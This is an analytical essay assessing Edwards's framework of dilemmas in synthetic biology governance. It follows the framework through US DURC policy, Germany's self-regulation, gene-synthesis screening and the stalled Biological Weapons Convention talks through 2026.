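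American policy on DURC shows the limits of those systems. In *The Construction of New Security Concerns in the Life Sciences*, a paper for a National Academies committee, Evans (2017) points out that the policy relies on weighing risks against benefits, which universities and even intelligence agencies find hard to do. The NSABB had itself observed that virtually all life-science research arguably has dual-use potential. Evans argues that when the government singles out a small group of experiments for oversight, it reinforces the idea that the rest carry no potential for harm. He thinks policy-makers have spent too much effort on governing recognised dangers and too little on how something comes to count as a danger, which is close to the question that first drew Edwards to the subject.

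*Editing Biosecurity* (2018), a study of genome editing from the period when Edwards was finishing the book, addresses the same dilemma in almost the same words. It describes its task as managing the "often-competing demands of promoting innovation and preventing misuse". The four study leads and seven research assistants worked with fourteen experts from security, the life sciences, policy, industry and ethics, and held three invitation-only workshops. The range of experts was sensible, but if Edwards is right about the limits of expert knowledge, adding more kinds of expert can only partly help, and an invitation-only workshop is an awkward place to decide how much risk the public should bear.

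States face a dilemma of insecurity. A technology that laboratories around the world can use is hard for any one country to control, so each has a reason to want common rules. But each also has rivals, and may not want rules that expose or restrict its own programmes. Edwards (2019), in *Synthetic Biology and Dilemmas of Insecurity*, argues that national preoccupations still dominate and limit the kinds of concern states can deal with together, especially in the United Nations system. Synthetic biology intensifies the conflict because people present it as both a threat and a benefit to global security. A government can therefore see it as both a shared danger and an advantage it can't leave to others.

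The BWC's review of science and technology illustrates this. Under the treaty, members must take account of relevant scientific and technological developments at their review conferences, which they hold about every five years. From 2012 to 2015 they also discussed the subject at annual meetings. At the 2016 review conference, members failed to agree on a substantial programme of further work, and they did not settle on one until December 2017. In August 2018 they held a two-day meeting of experts on science and technology, with genome editing as a special topic.

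The experts could discuss new developments, such as synthetic biology, but not decide anything. They reported to the annual meeting of members, which works by consensus, so any member could block a shared conclusion. In December 2018 that meeting could not agree on any outcome from the year's expert discussions. The experts also had no scientific advisory board like the one that serves the treaty banning chemical weapons.

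This matters most when the suspected danger is another government. In the Bulletin's article, the writer Charlet worries that advances in biotechnology could tempt states to revive their biological weapons programmes or start new ones. DARPA's Insect Allies programme, which aimed to develop insects that would carry protective viruses to crops, shows how hard it is to settle such fears. In 2018 it set off a heated debate about its dual-use potential, according to the trade outlet SynBioBeta. An insect that can deliver a helpful virus might also deliver a harmful one. The United States could explain its intentions, but a suspicious government could not verify them.

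### What the framework can explain

In his thesis, Edwards complained that the study of dual-use research lacked comprehensive frameworks to explain how and why countries were developing their policies. The three dilemmas cannot fill that gap on their own. The United States and Britain both faced pressure to exploit synthetic biology and to be careful with it, so this pressure can't explain why only one had a large biodefence research programme. Edwards needs his earlier work on laws and institutions to explain that difference. Opper also looks beyond the shared problem in a University of Hamburg dissertation on why Germany's response to DURC differs from that of other Western countries. He examines how people come to associate particular technologies with insecurity.

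On this reading, the dilemmas are mostly a way to sort problems. That has some value, because people often argue about the duties of scientists when they really disagree about military competition. But Edwards's text also supports a more ambitious reading. In the introduction he calls the problems "distinct but interrelated", and if so, an answer to one can fail because of another. In 2018, for example, Google's staff settled a question of conscience by refusing to work on Maven. The Pentagon still wanted the software, partly because of competition with China and Russia, and other companies, and eventually Google, were willing to sell to it.

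On this reading, the framework explains why limits that innovators set for themselves are often fragile. It also leads to a testable prediction that voluntary limits should last when governments have little interest in what they forbid, and weaken when governments want it badly and can get it elsewhere. DNA screening fits the first part of this prediction, since it deprived governments of almost nothing they valued, and Google fits the second.

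Two cases are a weak test, especially since Edwards chose both as subjects before anyone framed the prediction. What happened at Google also has more local explanations. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's position, and that after 2018 the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A proper test would require looking for voluntary limits that survived strong government demand. If there are many, the framework is wrong about something important.

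The framework is less useful for policy, although Edwards presented it at Cambridge as an aid to designing policy. It gives a reason not to accept a code of conduct as a substitute for examining who funds and buys the research. It also suggests that, if people question innovation most readily while a field is new, governments should raise these questions early, before money and institutions settle them. But that is also when experts know least about where the field is going. The dilemmas also don't specify which body should ask the questions or what it should have the power to stop.

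Evans shows that a similar critique can lead to specific proposals. He wants to rebuild contact between scientists and the security and intelligence agencies, and to teach students about security as part of their discipline. He would also replace a 1985 presidential directive, which largely protects fundamental research from government control, with a statement that scientists and the state share responsibility for deciding what counts as a security concern. In slides for a talk, Evans points to an FBI unit that already visits laboratories and companies to build trust. He says that people outside the classified world generally consider the unit helpful, but that little of its work may last if its key members leave.

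Edwards's framework is useful for checking proposals like these. Closer contact with the FBI could help a scientist who is unsure what to do about a worrying result, and could help the government learn about it sooner. But other members of the BWC might trust American laboratories less if the scientists there worked closely with American intelligence.

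## Reception and later developments, 2019–2026

Few scholars have responded to the book in print. No journal appears to have reviewed it in full, and in March 2026 the University of Bath's research portal listed six citations for it, compared with twelve for an article on chemical weapons in Syria that Edwards had co-written a year before the book. The figures come from SciVal, a commercial service that may miss citations in books and theses. They suggest that hardly anyone has tested Edwards's framework, though they don't show whether he is right.

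Jan Opper's Hamburg dissertation, *Securing a Risky Future* (submitted in December 2025 and defended in July 2026), lists the book in its bibliography but does not discuss it in the introduction or conclusion. Its subject is still close to Edwards's, because it examines how the American idea of dual-use research of concern (DURC) spread to Germany.

### How Germany came to leave DURC to scientists

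Opper expected Germany, with its strict laws on genetic engineering, to regulate DURC closely. Instead he found a small group of specialists who disagreed about what counted as DURC but rarely about whether it was a security problem. He had planned to observe them at work, but the pandemic prevented this, so he analysed six American and German policy documents, starting with the Fink report.

He finds two pictures of the future in them: "techno-fix", in which biotechnology protects people from disease and attack, and "techno-fear", in which it gives someone the means to harm them. Each picture reinforces the other, since the more uses people imagine for a line of research, the more misuses they can imagine too. Risk assessment then offers a way to choose between the two. Once scientists have listed the dangers and agreed on safeguards, the bad future looks contained and the work can go ahead.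 Opper objects that this turns the political question of whether the public should accept the danger into a technical one that only scientists can answer.

Germany did consider an alternative after the dispute over the avian influenza papers. Two ministers asked the German Ethics Council for advice in 2012, and in 2014 it replied with the proposals that Edwards had described, including a legal definition of DURC. But a few months earlier, Germany's main research funder and its national academy of sciences had published a report that left responsibility with researchers and their institutions. Parliamentary hearings in 2015 ended without support for a new law, and Germany adopted the scientists' plan, with an ethics commission at each research institution to advise researchers.

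Opper thinks the scientists' plan won because it matched a way of talking about DURC that had already spread from the United States. The Ethics Council's report did not match that way of talking. The council doubted that anyone could predict the benefits or threats well enough for a risk assessment to settle the matter, and it wanted the public to have a say. Edwards raises similar doubts about risk management in the book's fifth chapter.

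Opper's explanation is incomplete. He finds much the same discourse in the American documents, yet the United States went on to pass laws and create oversight bodies, so discourse alone can't explain the different results. Edwards's thesis, which stressed the institutions each country already had, explains them better, and some of Opper's own evidence supports it. Germany had a tradition of academic self-government, and its main funder could make grants conditional on a review.

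### Two other approaches

*Building biosecurity for synthetic biology* (Trump, Galaitsi et al., 2020) begins with the same conflict as Edwards's book, between promoting a technology and preventing its misuse, but does not cite him. Its seventeen authors include Filippa Lentzos, who had helped to organise the criticism of fears about deskilling, and Kenneth Oye, who had worked on social questions at SynBERC.

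Trump and colleagues see the conflict largely as a problem of incentives. Scientists and companies currently pay for security out of their own budgets, to meet requirements that are often vague, and see little return. The group wants them to treat the expense as an investment. Synthetic biology needs public acceptance, which could collapse if poor oversight exposed people to harm, so paying for precautions also protects the industry's market. The chemical industry, their precedent, lobbied against the 1925 Geneva Protocol on chemical weapons, which the United States did not ratify for 50 years, but now strongly supports chemical arms control.

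The article also calls for involving social scientists and policy-makers early, and for countries to coordinate. As an example of what happens without wider scrutiny, it cites He Jiankui's experiment, which produced the first babies with edited genomes in 2018. A small circle knew about the work while it was under way and did nothing to stop it. The article argues for coordination partly because of gene drives, which spread a genetic change quickly through a wild population. An organism carrying one could cross a border, so a cautious country might bear its neighbour's risks without sharing the benefits.

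The investment argument makes sense for a company that depends on public goodwill. It is weaker for a small firm that can benefit from the industry's reputation without helping to maintain it, and weaker still for a military laboratory, which has no customers to lose. Trump and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to reward private actors for good security. Their suggestions, such as training journal editors and having funders ask about hazards, are sensible but don't solve that problem. Neither does Edwards's framework, though it makes the military case harder to overlook.

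*Cyberbiosecurity in the new normal* (Fouad 2024) examines a field that was just forming when Edwards was writing. Cyberbiosecurity deals with cyber attacks on biological research, data and manufacturing. In 2017 the US Department of Defense funded a project on it at the University of Nebraska, and a workshop attended by eight government agencies followed. Also in 2017, the NotPetya malware disrupted production at the drug company Merck, at an estimated cost of $670 million, and contributed to a vaccine shortage. Reports of hackers targeting COVID-19 research later made the field more prominent, although none of those attacks seriously damaged vaccine development.

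Fouad argues that cyberbiosecurity concentrates on spectacular future attacks, such as malware hidden in DNA, at the expense of ordinary present ones. This closely resembles the hype and institution building that Edwards describes in synthetic biology. Edwards also complains that policy gives too little attention to states. But hostile states get a great deal of attention in cyberbiosecurity, and Fouad thinks this encourages governments to guard genetic and health data as a national asset, which could shut poorer countries out of research they need. More attention to states may therefore make things worse if each government looks only at its rivals.

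### Edwards's recommendations after the book

Edwards has since written mostly about practical policy and the history of weapons, including a 2024 chapter on biological weapons before 1945. In an interview with Happymon Jacob for The Wire, an Indian news site, he discussed synthetic biology, the possible laboratory origin of the COVID-19 virus, and gaps in the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. The conversation also stressed the need for a concept of national security that covers more than threats from other states.

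He was one of six authors of a report on those treaties. Shang, Novossiolova and colleagues (2021), in *Biological and Chemical Security After COVID-19*, recommended that members of the BWC:

- make better use of a database that matches countries offering help with peaceful biology to countries seeking it
- agree on a process for reviewing the security implications of new research, supported by a code of conduct for scientists
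- improve the annual declarations they exchange about such things as biodefence work, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants, and make more use of voluntary peer review
- coordinate their preparations for deliberate outbreaks of disease
- agree on a new programme of meetings, and give the treaty's small support unit a wider mandate and more resources.

The recommendations on chemical weapons were blunter. The report called for sustained support for investigations into chemical attacks in Syria, so that those responsible could face justice. It also called for national moratoria on weapons containing chemicals that act on the central nervous system, until members of the chemical weapons treaty decide whether police may use them. Russia used such chemicals to end a theatre siege in Moscow in 2002, killing more than 120 hostages. The report also recommended that members decide which devices for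 spreading tear gas the treaty prohibits, since some can cover wide areas and could be filled with more dangerous chemicals. Both halves of the report emphasise what governments do, which Edwards had earlier accused policy-makers of neglecting.

In March 2022, Edwards and ten colleagues pointed out in *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry on The Biological Security Strategy* (Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues, 2022) that Britain had no national institution to coordinate biological security. A parliamentary committee had proposed a national centre in December 2020, but the government had not accepted the idea. Edwards and his colleagues revived the proposal and gave it a wider purpose. The centre would help assess research projects throughout their lives, expand education in biological security, and bring academics and civil society into policy-making. It would have a steering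 committee, an administrative arm, a group working on the national strategy, groups on particular technologies, and an office for dealing with industry and researchers.

The submission also asked for risk assessment at the earliest stages of developing and buying new technology, especially for defence, and for accountability throughout the life of military systems. Buyers as well as inventors would then have to answer questions about risk, as the book's discussion of Google would suggest. The submission also proposed a particular body to ask these questions, whereas the three dilemmas do not assign that job to anyone. But Hobson and colleagues gave the body no explicit power to stop a project, so a ministry could presumably ignore its advice.

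Both documents had several authors, and neither presents its recommendations as an application of the book. They are evidence of what Edwards was prepared to support, which was more conventional than the book's criticism of existing systems might suggest. Codes of conduct and education for scientists appear in both, although he had warned against relying on the conscience of individual researchers. The two positions are compatible if training supplements outside oversight rather than replacing it.

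### Gene-synthesis screening since 2019

DNA screening and the BWC talks both offer a rough test of the book's claims, although neither comparison is Edwards's own.

By 2020 most companies that make DNA to order belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check customers and the sequences those customers request. Trump and colleagues noted that no law required these checks. In January 2020 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security group, and the World Economic Forum proposed a technical consortium to develop a common screening system. Hobson and colleagues called DNA suppliers an important place for "oversight, regulation and legislation".

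In April 2024, the White House science office published a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screened orders. The NSABB's working group had asked for much the same rule in 2006. In May 2025, a presidential order told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, which reopened the details before the rule had become routine. Britain issued voluntary guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024.

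Much of this fits Edwards's account. Governments were slow to adopt a measure that industry had already developed. The American rule also works through research grants, so it has the same weakness as the country's biosafety rules. Trump and colleagues observed that much synthetic biology is now done without NIH money. The July 2026 ban on federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research also relies on control over funding.

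Screening also shows that policy can move beyond the individual scientist. A supplier that checks orders does not rely on the customer's conscience, and a funder that requires screening takes some responsibility for what its grants buy. Edwards's criticism of a debate centred on innovators therefore applies less well here than to Google's principles. His complaint about states still holds, because a government that wants a weapon can make its own DNA. Others may soon be able to as well. *80 questions for UK biological security* (Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues, 2021) lists tabletop DNA synthesis among the developments that could widen access to destructive capabilities. A laboratory with such a machine would not need to order DNA, so checks would have to cover the sale of the machine or the way it works.

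### The BWC talks since 2019

The BWC lacks inspections partly because negotiations on a protocol to strengthen the treaty collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Negotiators had spent years on the protocol and had discussed measures such as declarations and site visits. Shang and colleagues describe a lasting split since then between members that want a single comprehensive agreement and members that prefer to adopt smaller measures one at a time.

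Some of the smaller measures were very modest. Britain and several other countries, for instance, were pressing members to declare every vaccine plant on their territory, including plants licensed by another country's government. The proposals on science included a permanent review body and a model code of conduct. The treaty's review conference, which the pandemic delayed from 2021 to late 2022, set up a working group to consider compliance, verification, the review of science and other subjects. By the time of Guterres's message in December 2026, members had not agreed on a verification system or a permanent scientific body.

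This is what Edwards's dilemma of insecurity predicts, because effective checks on rivals would also expose a member's own laboratories. His claim that synthetic biology makes the conflict worse fits less well. The most damaging breakdown came in 2001, before the field had attracted much attention, and members still disagree about many of the same things. New technology may have made an agreement more urgent without being the main reason they can't reach one.

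The chemical treaty raises a further difficulty because its members include many of the same rivals, yet it has a permanent organisation that verifies declarations, investigates alleged attacks and takes advice from a scientific board. When members could not agree in 2018 on how to identify those responsible for chemical attacks, they put the matter to a vote. In 2020, two years after a Novichok attack in the English city of Salisbury, they added this group of Soviet nerve agents to the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals. Negotiators had originally left Novichoks out to avoid endangering the treaty.

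Rivalry between states therefore can't fully explain the BWC's weakness. Voting rules and existing institutions also matter, as Edwards's comparison of Britain and the United States would suggest. Shang and colleagues, including Edwards, urged Britain to keep using votes under the chemical treaty when consensus proved impossible. The BWC has no organisation comparable to the chemical treaty's to act on such a vote, and creating one would require the agreement its members have failed to reach since 2001. The chemical treaty's stronger machinery also has limits. Investigators attributed several attacks to Syrian government forces after Syria had joined, but they could not make Syria or Russia accept the findings.
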